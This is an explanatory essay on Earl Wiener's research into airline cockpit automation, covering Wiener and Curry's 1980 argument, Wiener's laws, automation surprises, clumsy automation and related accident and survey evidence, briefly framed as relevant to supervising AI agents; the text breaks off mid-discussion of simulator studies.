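# Earl Wiener's research on cockpit automation and its lessons for overseeing AI agents

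## Wiener and Curry's 1980 argument that automation does not remove human error

Earl Wiener was an American researcher in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. From the early 1980s he studied what happened to airline pilots when computers took over much of their flying. Writers on artificial intelligence now apply his findings to people who supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. Many of his ideas on automation go back to a 1980 paper he wrote with Renwick Curry of NASA. They asked whether handing a pilot's tasks to a machine gets rid of the pilot's mistakes.

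Wiener had a psychology degree from Duke University and a doctorate in psychology and industrial engineering from Ohio State, and he served as a pilot in the US Air Force and Army, according to the biographical note to Wiener and Nagel's *Human Factors in Aviation*. He also did research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for signals that seldom come. He worked in management science at the University of Miami, but he became known for watching airline crews at work from the jump seat, a spare seat in the cockpit, on projects that NASA funded. He died in June 2013, aged 80, according to Aviation Week's *Wiener's Laws* (2013).

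Three terms recur in his work. A glass cockpit is a flight deck whose main instruments are computer-driven screens, as on the Boeing 757, whose crews Wiener studied later in the 1980s. The flight management system (FMS) is the onboard computer that steers the aircraft along a route the pilots have programmed. A mode is a setting that determines what the automation controls and the target it is set to reach. The automation behaves differently in different modes, so a pilot who has the wrong mode in mind will misread what the aircraft is doing. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed on approach to Strasbourg in January 1992. The crew wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but had selected the vertical speed mode, so the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute, several times too fast. The two displays looked very similar, and the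 pilots did not notice the problem in time.

### The question in 1980

Wiener and Curry (1980) wrote *Flight-Deck Automation* when glass cockpits were only just arriving, and their cases came from the autopilots, navigation computers and alarms of the 1970s. They started from two statements that they found in nearly every paper on the subject. The first was that machines are extremely good at moment-to-moment control, and a flexible human can stand by in case they break down. The second was that humans are not good at standing by, because they miss critical signals and make errors of their own. Wiener and Curry accepted both statements but disputed the hope, common among engineers, that designers could therefore automate human error out of the system.

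Wiener and Curry argued that automation does not remove human error because it replaces the crew's old tasks with new ones. Someone has to enter the data, watch the device, decide whether an alarm is genuine and take over when the device fails, and people can make mistakes in each of these tasks. The argument depends on there being a human crew, which Wiener and Curry assumed throughout. They thought a pilotless airliner was technically possible but would be socially and politically unacceptable for the foreseeable future.

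By 1980, microprocessors had made it feasible to automate almost any cockpit function. Wiener and Curry asked which functions should be automated, now that most could be. They thought it "highly questionable" that giving functions to machines always made the whole system safer, and they saw some reason to believe that flight-deck automation had already gone past the optimal level.

Wiener and Curry thought strong forces were driving cockpit automation, and they were not hostile to it. One force was technology, which they called a facilitating factor rather than a goal. Another was safety, since investigators attributed more than half of aircraft accidents to human error. The third was money. Jet fuel had risen from about 38 cents a gallon in 1978 to 70 cents by the end of 1979, and an analysis of one large US airline had found that a 3% saving in fuel could raise profits by 23%. Even leaving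 safety aside, they judged cockpit automation a very good investment.

Their best example of a success was the ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is in danger of flying into the ground. After Congress made it mandatory in 1974, such accidents fell dramatically in the United States and worldwide. Pilots often denounced the device for its false alarms. Wiener and Curry considered these alarms annoying and potentially dangerous, but on balance they still viewed the system very favorably.

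### Accidents with automatic equipment

Wiener and Curry cited accidents and incidents in which automation had changed the form of human error instead of removing it. One crew entered their latitude as north instead of south while setting up an inertial navigation system, which tracks position by sensing the aircraft's own motion. Neither the crew nor the computer detected the mistake until after takeoff, and the aircraft had to turn back because nobody could reset the system in flight. At Denver in 1976, a false stall warning went off just as a DC-9 was about to leave the ground. The pilots abandoned the takeoff and ran off the end of the runway. Both had met false warnings on takeoff before, but with only a split second to decide, they had little choice but to believe this one.

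The crash of a Nord 262, a small twin-engine propeller airliner, on March 10, 1979, is the case that best fits the argument. The aircraft had an autofeather device, which senses when an engine has lost power during takeoff or the initial climb and "feathers" its propeller, turning the blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag. Wiener and Curry explain that the device is meant to prevent a well-known mistake, in which a crew with one dead engine hurriedly shuts down the other one.

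The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the flight in its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979). Swift Aire Flight 235 left Los Angeles with four passengers and three crew. Shortly after the landing gear came up, a passenger heard a pop, and the right engine stopped after autofeather operated. Power on the left engine increased and the aircraft kept climbing for a moment, but then the left engine stopped too. The crew radioed that they were going down, and when the controller asked whether they wanted to return to land, they replied, "We lost both of them." The aircraft had reached about 700 feet. Roughly half a minute after it began to descend from that height, it hit Santa Monica Bay, where both pilots and one passenger drowned.

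According to Wiener and Curry, the right engine had never lost power. They attributed the false shutdown to a broken hose in the sensing mechanism. The crew then shut down the good engine, the error that autofeather is meant to prevent.

The evidence for this account is good but has gaps. The NTSB named the crew's mismanagement of the emergency as the probable cause and the lack of vital restart information in the cockpit as a contributing factor. Its tests showed that contact with fuel or solvent had weakened the rubber hose and left it liable to rupture without warning, but the laboratory could not tell whether the hose broke before the engine stopped or in the crash. The aircraft carried no voice or data recorder, so nobody knows what the pilots saw or said when they chose the left engine. *Safety Recommendation(s) A-80-1 and -2* (1980), a letter to the head of the Federal Aviation Administration,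 says only that the pilot "apparently" misidentified the failed engine.

The NTSB documented 20 false autofeathers in under nine months at Ransome Airlines, another operator of the Nord 262. None had gone into the federal database of defects because they had not happened in flight. Swift Aire had reported just one in that period. The crash shows that automation can set off the error it was built to prevent. Whether autofeather did more harm than good also depends on how often it worked as intended and kept a crew from choosing wrongly, which no accident report can show.

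Wiener and Curry used a better-known accident to illustrate a failure of monitoring, which means watching a process for deviations without controlling it directly. On the night of December 29, 1972, an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 was approaching Miami when a landing gear light failed to come on. The crew put the aircraft on autopilot at 2,000 feet and worked on the light. While they were struggling to refit the bulb assembly, the autopilot disengaged and the aircraft began a slow spiral down. An altitude alert chimed, but nobody reacted, and the aircraft crashed in the Everglades. The NTSB counted 99 dead among the 176 people aboard, with two more dying later, and gave the crew's failure to monitor as the probable cause. Wiener and Curry complained that autopilots tend to fail "gracefully", so smoothly that the crew may not notice. A Pan American Boeing 707 had lost 30,000 feet over the Atlantic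 after such a disengagement before its pilots recovered.

### Control, monitoring and middling reliability

Wiener and Curry counted alarms as cockpit automation, a term people usually apply to autopilots and similar systems, because an alarm does monitoring that a person would otherwise do. They therefore drew automation of control and automation of monitoring as separate dimensions in a diagram. The human monitors the computer when control is automated, and the computer monitors the human when monitoring is automated. A designer can increase either without the other. A pilot who flies by hand with a ground proximity alarm has manual control and automated monitoring, while one who watches the instruments during a hands-off automatic landing has automated control and manual monitoring. They labeled the manual end of the diagram with high workload and fatigue, and the automated end with boredom,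 complacency and erosion of competence.

Automated monitoring had also become a burden. Manufacturers had tended to add a warning after each serious accident, and the number of warnings and cautions had grown from 188 on the Boeing 707 to 455 on the 747. Pilots under pressure tend to focus on one thing at a time, and a single fault can set off many alarms, some of them misleading.

In the same paper, Wiener and Curry conjectured that if equipment fails often, operators expect trouble and become adept at handling it. If it almost never fails, there is little for them to detect. Equipment in between may be the most insidious, because it works well enough to seem highly reliable, but operators cannot cope when it fails.

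A little arithmetic makes the idea clearer. Suppose a device fails on a fraction *f* of flights and the crew mishandles a fraction *m* of those failures, so that harm follows on *f* × *m* of all flights. Better engineering lowers *f*, but it may raise *m*, since crews lose both the expectation of failure and the practice. With invented figures:

- A poor device fails on one flight in 10, and the crew mishandles one failure in 10,000. Harm follows on one flight in 100,000.
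- A middling device fails on one flight in 1,000, and the crew mishandles one failure in 10. Harm follows on one flight in 10,000.
- An excellent device fails on one flight in a million, and the crew mishandles every failure. Harm follows on one flight in a million.

The middling device gives the worst result. Whether real equipment behaves like this depends on how steeply *m* rises, and Wiener and Curry had no measurements of that. They offered the idea as plausible and listed it among questions for research.

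Some later evidence also supports the claim that reliable equipment changes how people behave, though it does not show which level of reliability is worst. In the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) found signs in incident reports that pilots had come to use backup devices as their main source of warning after a period of dependable service. He cites two takeoff accidents, at Detroit and Dallas, in which the crews had apparently not checked the aircraft's configuration as their procedures required and the automatic warning also did not work.

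Wiener and Curry ended with 15 guidelines for designers and airlines, which Wiener reprinted in *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error* (1993). The first is that operators should be able to understand easily what a system is doing, so that they can notice when it is working wrongly and find out why. Wiener and Curry also recommended providing a way to check what the crew has typed in, which would have helped the crew with the wrong latitude, and preventing excessive peaks in task demand. They said airlines should train, motivate and evaluate people to monitor effectively.

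That last piece of advice seems to conflict with the premise that people are poor monitors. Wiener and Curry gave a partial answer. They thought much of the pilots' difficulty came from having to watch many systems while doing other things, and that people are clearly better than any machine at some tasks, such as noticing that a colleague has become incapacitated. Where automation leaves people with very little to do, Wiener and Curry recommended giving them meaningful duties connected with the main task, and warned against make-work.

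### Wiener's laws

Over the years, Wiener condensed some of this into a list of sayings. Asaf Degani, a former student, sent them to Aviation Week after Wiener's death, and the magazine published them as "Wiener's Laws". There are 15, numbered 17 to 31, with a note that the first 16 are "intentionally left blank". Aviation Week had no explanation for the gap. Degani said some of the laws are funny and some are "dead serious".

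Law 17, one of the serious ones, reads "Every device creates its own opportunity for human error." Wiener had many cases to generalize from. In a report he reprinted in 1993, a pilot described an approach to Atlanta on which the captain turned a knob to set a heading for later use. The knob also worked as a button, and the captain unknowingly pressed it slightly. This switched the autopilot from following the runway's radio beam to holding a heading, and the aircraft drifted toward the approach path of the parallel runway until the crew and the controller noticed. Separate controls for the two functions would have made this mistake impossible.

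Wiener goes further in Law 19, claiming that "digital devices tune out small errors while creating opportunities for large errors." A navigation computer holds a course more exactly than a person does, but one wrong entry can put the aircraft in the wrong hemisphere. As a general claim about automation, though, the law is a hypothesis, and a direct test did not support it. Wiener and his colleagues compared crews flying a traditional DC-9 in a simulator with crews flying an MD-88, a glass-cockpit aircraft of the same family. Wiener reported no statistically significant difference in the severity of their errors, and two independent analyses agreed. This single null result does not refute the law, since large errors are rare and a simulator session is short, but Wiener conceded that the evidence was "not entirely supportive".

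Wiener's law 28, "Any pilot who can be replaced by a computer should be," is a joke with no study behind it, and the 1980 paper had set aside the idea of a pilotless airliner. Law 29 is closer to a rule of thumb: "Whenever you solve a problem you usually create one." Under this law, the most one can hope for is that the new problem is less critical than the old one. The ground proximity alarm met that standard because the false alarms it introduced were less serious than the crashes it prevented, but autofeather did not meet it on Flight 235.

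### The accident record since 1980

Aircraft introduced after 1980 were far more automated than earlier ones, and much safer. One might have expected them to be no safer if cockpit automation had already passed its best point by 1980. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts Western-built jets into four generations and gives a ten-year average rate of fatal accidents for each.

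| Generation, with starting year | Typical cockpit technology | Fatal accidents per million flights | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1952) | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 | Early 1980s |
| 2 (1964) | More elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | Late 2000s |
| 3 (1980) | Glass cockpit and FMS | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 (1988) | Fly-by-wire: computers carry out the pilot's commands and keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 | 2025 |

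Automation does not deserve all the credit for the fall, because the figures come from different dates and the whole industry changed between them. Airbus also credits regulation, training and safety culture, and it has an interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Comparing the third and fourth generations avoids the difference in dates, but fourth-generation aircraft are newer designs in more than their cockpits. The figures leave out the Boeing 787 crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified its cause.

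Airbus's breakdown by type of accident is more informative. Fatal crashes in which a crew flew a controllable aircraft into the ground were 87% rarer in the third generation than in the second. Navigation displays and the FMS, which show pilots where they are, plausibly helped. Improved terrain warnings plausibly helped too, and they automate monitoring, which is the kind of automation Wiener and Curry had praised.

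Accident rates for individual aircraft types show that factors other than automation matter a great deal. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives the older 727 a rate of 0.72 fatal hull losses (accidents that kill someone and destroy the aircraft) per million departures. The glass-cockpit 757 and 767 have rates of 0.21 and 0.13, which is consistent with automation helping. But the Airbus A310 and the MD-11, which belong to the same generation as the 757, have rates of 1.89 and 1.86. Those two fleets were small, so a few accidents greatly affect their rates. Even so, the presence of a glass cockpit cannot explain the ninefold gap between the 757 and the A310. Who flew these aircraft, where, and with what training must explain some of the gap, along with details of design.

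The accident record counts against the simplest form of the 1980 suspicion, since flying did not become more dangerous as automation increased. Billings had reached that view by 1991, after ten years of highly automated jets with two-pilot crews, during which US accident rates had stayed level or declined. A narrower version of the suspicion remains possible, because accident rates don't show whether a different division of work between pilots and computers would have been even safer.

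The claim that automation does not remove human error has held up much better. Billings described accidents involving automation as a new class of mishap that appeared even as the older kind of terrain crash declined. In 2013 a working group of regulators and industry, cited by Gawron, found that pilots were still confusing autopilot modes and making mistakes in programming the FMS. In an Australian government survey in the late 1990s, pilots on the whole did not think designers had gone too far with automation, a question Wiener had raised earlier. But they reported trouble selecting modes and tracking which one was active, and said they were sometimes unaware of what the autopilot was doing.

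## "What's it doing now?": why experienced pilots were surprised by their aircraft

Wiener found that even pilots who knew a glass cockpit well could lose track of what it was doing. He studied Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines for three years, and volunteers answered his questionnaires in 1986 and 1987. In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989), he reported that they were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on workload, errors and their ability to manage a flight.

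Among the pilots Wiener surveyed who had more than a year on the 757, about 55% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20% agreed that there were still modes and features of the FMS they did not understand. At least a third of these pilots therefore reported surprises without agreeing that there were modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, took both percentages from Wiener's charts.

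Wiener summed up his findings in the three questions he said pilots asked most often in glass cockpits: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" Sarter and Woods quote that wording, but in later retellings the first question became "What's it doing now?", and some writers credit Wiener with a fourth, "How did I get here?" Sarter and Woods gave one of their papers a similar title, "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?"

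Researchers use the term "automation surprise" for cases where automation does something its operator did not expect or cannot explain. These surprises can happen without an equipment failure. Wiener's short conference summary, *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, described the equipment as highly reliable and working "as advertised". He treated complacency as a further concern. A complacent pilot trusts the automation and stops checking it, but a pilot who is watching the instruments closely may still not understand what the aircraft is doing.

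### A survey of surprises

Wiener's ratings showed how many pilots the automation surprised, but not what it had done. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, of Ohio State University, sent a survey to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. The survey repeated Wiener's two statements and asked pilots to describe incidents they had experienced.

This time 67% agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% that there were modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods considered this a replication of Wiener's results, although the 45% is more than double his figure. A likely reason is that his figures covered only pilots with over a year on the aircraft, while many of theirs were newer to it. Of the 19 who had flown another glass cockpit before, only two reported modes they did not understand, but eight reported surprises. Experience may fill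 gaps in knowledge more than it prevents surprises, though 19 pilots are too few to be sure.

The incidents fell into several groups, of which these are the main ones:

| Problem | Reports | What pilots described |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected data entries | 54 | The computer refused an entry, usually because the fleet was running three software versions with different formats |
| Logic of vertical navigation | 38 | Pilots could not picture the climb or descent the computer had planned, or it did not start down when they expected |
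| Mode changes nobody commanded | 28 | The system switched modes on reaching a target or to keep the aircraft within safe limits |
| Rarely used features | 14 | Pilots did not understand them, but did not think them critical |
| Unclear active target | 10 | A value set in one place overrode a value entered in another |
| Too many methods | 10 | Pilots had to learn and choose among many ways to do one task |
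| Entries that did not carry over | 9 | A change on one page of the computer left a related page as it was |
| Partial failures | 3 | Pilots could not tell what was still working |

Only three reports involved partial failures of the system. In most of the others, the automation worked as designed.

In one example, a descent failed to start. The crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet and had entered that altitude in the computer. Air traffic control then told them to level off at 29,000 feet. They did, but left the old cruise altitude in the computer.

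Later the pilots were relying on vertical navigation, the mode in which the FMS flies a programmed climb or descent. The aircraft was supposed to start down at the "top of descent", which the computer calculates so that the aircraft reaches lower altitudes where it should. It reached the point shown on the display with the autopilot, automatic throttles and vertical navigation all engaged, but it stayed level. By the time the pilots traced the problem to the old cruise altitude, they had passed the top of descent and their speed had dropped from 280 knots to 190.

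When the pilots did start the descent, the aircraft was well above the path the computer had calculated. To get back down to it, the computer made the aircraft descend at 6,000 feet per minute, which triggered an air traffic control alert. The aircraft also accelerated to its maximum permitted speed, because of the same unchanged number that had earlier made it too slow.

### Where the surprises came from

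That crew could see that the aircraft was not descending, but had to work out that an old entry was the cause. Sarter and Woods thought weak feedback of this sort was a common factor in the incidents. The information pilots needed was often in the cockpit, but scattered over several displays and many pages of the computer. Finding and combining it took time that pilots might not have in flight.

Pilots need less feedback from a system when they can predict its behavior, but many had an incomplete mental model of how the system worked. They programmed the route on a keyboard and screen, and used a panel of knobs and buttons to select modes and set individual targets such as an altitude or heading. Engineers had designed the two as parts of one system, but pilots tended to regard the panel as a separate system they could "escape" to when programming became too complicated.

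The settings interacted, however. Before a programmed descent could begin, the pilot also had to set a lower altitude on the panel. Pilots who forgot would stay at cruising altitude past the top of descent and lose speed, much like the crew with the old entry. The same behavior could therefore have two causes, and a pilot who knew only one could waste time looking in the wrong place.

Some surprises came from mode changes that nobody had commanded. If a pilot selected too steep a climb or descent in vertical speed mode, the aircraft's speed could leave its permitted range. The system would then switch to another mode to protect the speed, and the rate of climb or descent might change sharply. The protection was useful, but the pilot had to notice that the aircraft was now flying to a different target.

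Pilots could also change a mode without realizing it. Sarter and Woods cite the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of one he had set earlier, and this also activated a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle and the automation ignores any altitude limits programmed earlier. The crew discovered the problem 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know how close the aircraft was to the earlier altitude, and so had no reason to expect a mode change or look for one.

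Surprises were harder to explain when a long delay separated an entry from its effect. Several pilots described lowering their cruising speed in the computer, then finding that the aircraft accelerated when the descent began. The new speed had not carried over to the descent page, which still held the original, higher speed. By the time the aircraft accelerated, the pilot might have had no reason to connect it with the earlier entry. Such delays also make it harder to learn from experience, because a pilot who never finds the cause cannot correct the misunderstanding behind it.

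### Training sessions and a simulator experiment

A survey depends on what pilots notice and remember, so Sarter and Woods also watched 10 crews learning to fly the 737-300 during 15 simulator sessions. Few pilots had trouble with the basics after the early sessions, but in the later ones many still had gaps in their understanding of how the parts of the FMS worked together.

Sarter and Woods thought the training relied too much on "recipes" for particular tasks. A pilot might have what psychologists call inert knowledge, correctly describing what the automatic throttles do during a normal takeoff but being unable to use that knowledge when asked about an abandoned takeoff.

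Sarter and Woods then tested pilots' mode awareness, the ability to keep track of what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next. Twenty airline pilots took part; 14 had flown the 737-300 in service and six were finishing their training. Each flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control, while an observer recorded what the pilot did. The researchers built the flight around problems from the survey and asked the pilot questions at quiet moments.

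Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up an approach. They had far more trouble with unusual situations. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots with the automatic throttles on. Below 64 knots, the automation will push the throttles forward again if the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen pilots left out that step. The other four gave the right answer immediately, but one of them did not know why the step was necessary.

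The pilots also had trouble leaving the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the runway's radio beams, as they might have to if a controller ordered a sudden turn to avoid another aircraft. Three pilots knew all three ways to leave the mode, and seven knew none. Trying a method that does not work would waste time in a real emergency.

During the final descent, the researchers cut off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking directly at the display, so complacency is a poor explanation. The main cue was that some symbols had disappeared. This is good evidence of weak feedback, though it is not strictly an automation surprise, because the researchers were simulating an equipment failure.

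Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to engage a mode after entering new targets, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the two groups differed greatly on only three of the tasks in the flight. Five of the experienced pilots engaged the approach mode without first setting a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft didn't start to descend.

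### How far the evidence goes

The experiment shows that pilots could fly the aircraft competently in normal conditions and still misunderstand it. Because Sarter and Woods chose situations they expected to be difficult, the results do not show how often this caused trouble on real flights. In some tests, pilots described an action rather than performing it. The sessions were also not filmed, since pilots and their unions would have been unlikely to agree to it, so nobody could check the observer's notes against a recording.

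The surveys have other weaknesses. Only 15% of the pilots who received Sarter and Woods's survey replied, and those with an incident to report may have been more likely to reply. The number of reports in each group is a poor guide to how often that problem arose per flight.

*Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, an undated draft, raises a deeper objection. The researchers repeated part of Wiener's survey about ten years later with Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at a different airline. The pattern of answers in the 562 usable replies closely matched Wiener's. They found this stability suspicious because pilots by then had much more experience of glass cockpits.

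They then interviewed pilots who were about to train on the Airbus A320 at another airline. Some of these pilots had never flown a highly automated aircraft, yet they voiced much the same concerns as those who had. The researchers used the interviews to predict whether answers to a survey statement would cluster around one opinion or split between two. Nine of their ten predictions were correct, including those for the two statements about surprise and understanding. They concluded that survey answers reflect a mixture of personal experience and beliefs shared across the profession.

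This is a good reason not to treat 55% as a measurement of how often automation surprises pilots. The predictions are weaker evidence than they look, though, because the researchers already had the survey results when they made them. Pilots may also share these beliefs because the beliefs are accurate. And professional culture cannot explain why 16 pilots left out a necessary step in a simulator.

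Pilots' own reports may even understate the problem. In the simulator, Sarter and Woods found more difficulties, and more severe ones, than the surveys had led them to expect, particularly among experienced pilots. One pilot told them afterward, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots could rely on a few familiar methods for years without running into the gaps in their knowledge.

### Training or better design

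In the 1990s, Wiener returned to the question of training with Rebecca Chute and John Moses. They followed pilots at Continental Airlines, which was acquiring its first glass cockpits, and reported the results in Flight Safety Foundation's *Transition to Glass* (1999). They began with 150 volunteers starting training on the 757. The pilots answered questionnaires on the first day, three or four months after training, and after about a year of flying the aircraft. Ninety-nine completed all three.

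Among the 83 pilots whose answers the researchers could compare, 35 (42%) agreed on the second questionnaire that there were still 757 modes and features they did not understand. On the third, 20 (24%) agreed, which is close to the 20% in Wiener's earlier study. By then 97% of those who answered said they felt comfortable in the aircraft, so some pilots must have felt comfortable while knowing they did not fully understand it.

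The fall suggests that pilots learn a good deal on the job, but it cannot show how much the training contributed, because the study had no comparison group with different training. Pilots who left the 757 also often dropped out of the study. A result from Continental complicates the findings of the 737 survey. After training, pilots with earlier glass-cockpit experience did not answer significantly differently from pilots without it.

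Wiener, Chute and Moses found that pilots often made errors with the flight computer during the first year, such as confusing one mode with another. To reduce these errors, they proposed simple simulators on which pilots could experiment freely with the computer. They also suggested that airlines consider a follow-up day of training during that year, though they admitted it would be very expensive. They argued that examiners should let pilots choose their own modes on a test flight, because a pilot who has to use full automation throughout cannot show judgment about when to use it.

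Sarter and Woods also wanted better training, with more explanation of how the whole system works and practice that continues after pilots qualify. They wanted displays that clearly show the system's current state, its mode changes and the pilot's options. None of these studies tested a redesigned display against improved training, so the choice between them rests on argument. Training seems the natural remedy when a pilot does not know that the throttles will move forward again. It is a poor remedy when the only warning is a symbol disappearing, because the pilot has to notice that the symbol is gone while busy with something else. For the rejected entries, the largest group in the table, the obvious remedy would have been for the airline to run the same software on all its aircraft.

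Pilots' poor understanding of modes persisted after the first generation of glass cockpits. Air Facts Journal's *On automation and airmanship* (2020) quotes a 2014 Flight Safety Foundation guide, which said multiple studies had shown that many pilots poorly understand aspects of the automation's modes. The guide partly blamed training that stresses pressing the right buttons over building an accurate mental model. Sarter and Woods had made a similar complaint about recipes two decades earlier. The guide also said that pilots cannot monitor a complex system if they are unsure how to operate it or what the aircraft will do in each mode.

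## Clumsy automation: help when it is quiet, extra work when it is busy

The pilots in Wiener's 757 study complained about surprises, and they also had mixed feelings about workload, the demand that tasks place on a person at a given moment. Designers often use technology to shift work from people to machines, as Woods, Dekker and colleagues point out in a chapter on its clumsy use. Wiener thought that some cockpit automation reduced the crew's workload at the wrong times.

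Wiener used the term "clumsy automation" for automation whose benefits come mainly when workload is low and whose demands come mainly when it is high. Sarter and Woods trace the term to a chapter he published in 1988 and to his 1989 report on the 757. A presentation at GSAW (2013), a workshop on satellite ground systems, quotes him at second hand as saying that some glass cockpits created bottlenecks "where pilots are least able to deal with them".

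Sarter and Woods add that the busy periods are "event-driven", meaning that outside events set the pace. A crew can usually put off a task for a few minutes in cruise, but on approach the aircraft keeps moving toward the runway even if the pilots haven't finished typing.

Clumsiness is therefore a matter of timing, which separates it from unreliability, confusing design and controls that are hard to use. Equipment can be clumsy while working exactly as its designers intended, and a pilot who understands the FMS perfectly still needs time to program it. A keyboard that is merely hard to use is as awkward at the gate as in the air. These other faults can still make clumsiness worse. If the FMS rejects an entry and the crew loses a minute, it can probably spare that minute at the gate but may not be able to on approach.

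Wiener and Curry had come close to the idea in 1980, in their guideline on preventing excessive peaks in task demand. They reasoned that pilots put monitoring second to tasks that events force on them, so an overloaded crew has no time left to watch the aircraft. They hoped that automation could keep the peaks down, whereas Wiener's later term describes automation that raises them. Wiener and Curry also thought that a computer would have great difficulty sensing when its operator was overloaded, so pilots would have to learn to call on the automation for help.

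### How the work piles up near the airport

Pilots program the whole route before leaving the gate, and if nothing changes, they have little to add in flight. The FMS reduces their work during cruise, which was already the quietest part of most flights.

Near an airport, plans often change. Controllers have to fit many aircraft onto a few runways, so they may give a crew a different runway, altitude or speed at short notice. Chandra (1989), in *An Evaluation of Automation for Flight Path Management in Transport Category Aircraft*, a master's thesis at MIT, set out what a crew does next:

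1. A pilot listens to the controller and writes down the new instruction.
2. The pilot decides whether it is acceptable and reads it back, clearing up any misunderstanding.
3. The pilot types the changes into the FMS.
4. The pilot activates the new route.

Crews of older aircraft also had to write down an instruction and read it back, but they had no stored route to retype. Retyping is a "heads-down" task, meaning the pilot is looking at a screen and keyboard inside the cockpit. The other pilot is flying, so neither is free to look for other aircraft. Both may also have charts to read and flaps and landing gear to set.

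Typing can also go wrong, and the rejected entries in the Sarter and Woods survey often came when pilots were under time pressure. Usually they were entering a crossing restriction, an instruction to pass a certain point at a certain altitude, which a controller had given during the approach. The message "Invalid Entry" did not help pilots find the format their version of the software needed, and in some cases the delay contributed to the aircraft breaking its altitude limits.

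In six other reports, which involved no typing, pilots could not get out of the approach mode, which also gave many pilots trouble in the simulator experiment. One crew was on its final descent when a controller suddenly told the pilots to stay at their current altitude and turn left 90 degrees to keep clear of other traffic. They selected the modes for holding an altitude and a heading, but neither would engage, so they turned off all the automatic flight systems. The approach mode is a great help on an undisturbed approach, but when the controller interrupted this one, the crew had to deal with the automation at low altitude before they could make an ordinary turn.

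### Why crews switch to simpler modes

In the extreme case, pilots turn everything off. More often, they stop programming the FMS and switch to the panel of knobs, a move Sarter and Woods described as an "escape". The aircraft responds quickly, and the pilot can see the selected targets on the panel instead of looking for them in the computer's pages. This is also sensible, because these simpler modes exist for times when a pilot has to intervene quickly.

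After the switch, however, the crew loses the planned descent just when it would be useful, and has to keep track of which targets the aircraft is now following. Some pilots in the survey had programmed a descent properly, but a controller interrupted it with an unexpected turn or level-off. After complying, they were unsure whether re-engaging vertical navigation would return them to the planned descent. Sarter and Woods found that pilots often had trouble moving between levels of automation, and these moves are most likely during busy climbs and descents.

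### Why average workload can mislead

Automation can lower a crew's average workload while increasing it at the busiest moments. In an invented example, a crew can handle at most 100 units of work at once, and a controller changes the runway five minutes before the end of a two-hour flight.

| Part of the flight | Minutes | Workload without an FMS | Workload with an FMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 20 | 65 | 55 |
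| Cruise | 80 | 40 | 15 |
| Arrival, before the runway change | 15 | 70 | 50 |
| Arrival, after the runway change | 5 | 90 | 110 |
| Average over the flight | 120 | 50 | 30 |

The FMS cuts the average workload from 50 to 30. But it raises the peak from a manageable 90 to 110, which leaves the crew with about half a minute of work that it cannot fit into those five minutes. If Wiener and Curry were right about priorities, the crew will probably drop some of its monitoring.

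Even an average for the arrival alone would hide the problem, because it falls from 75 without the FMS to 65 with it. The 15 easier minutes outweigh the five harder ones. On a flight with no runway change, the FMS would have made the whole trip easier.

### What pilots reported

Wiener's own results fit this picture, but he did not measure peaks in workload. In his conference summary of the 757 work, he wrote that workload "may be increased or decreased". He also reported that crews spent less time looking outside near airports. He thought high-technology cockpits needed less physical work but more planning, monitoring and choosing between options. Air traffic control also limited how far crews could use the 757's advanced features, especially vertical navigation, because a computer can only fly an efficient planned descent if controllers let the crew keep to the plan.

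Chandra sent a survey to 250 United Airlines pilots of aircraft with an FMS, and 46 replied. On the whole, they rated their workload lower with the FMS than without it in every phase except ground operations, and the reduction was largest in cruise.

As in the invented example, the FMS probably makes most arrivals easier and some harder. This would explain why pilots' ratings showed lower workload in the descent and around the airport, which seems to count against Wiener's idea. The same pilots told Chandra that entering a changed instruction near the airport was often a "high workload situation". Their estimates of the share of their arrivals and departures with at least one change centered on 20 to 30%. One pilot refused to give a single rating for the area around the airport, marking workload as lower "when programmed ahead of time" and higher "with last minute changes". Another wrote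 that the computer reduced workload in cruise, "where you have lots of time anyhow", and increased it on departure and arrival.

This evidence is suggestive but limited. Fewer than one pilot in five replied, and Chandra expected late changes to be a problem and wrote questions aimed at them. Pilots' reports of high workload after a late change also don't show that the change would have been easier in an older aircraft, where a new runway is unwelcome too. Only a few pilots made that comparison in their comments.

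The airlines evidently thought the problem was real. United prohibited its crews from reprogramming the FMS below 10,000 feet, and Delta gave its pilots similar advice.

### What happened in simulators

Surveys depend on what pilots remember, so simulator experiments are a useful check. Wiener worked on the comparison of DC-9 and MD-88 crews, which covered workload as well as errors. In *The impact of cockpit automation on crew coordination and communication*, Kanki, Gregorich and colleagues (1991) had volunteer airline crews fly a mission in a simulator of either the DC-9-30 or the MD-88. They evaluated the crews' performance and collected workload ratings and answers to attitude questionnaires.

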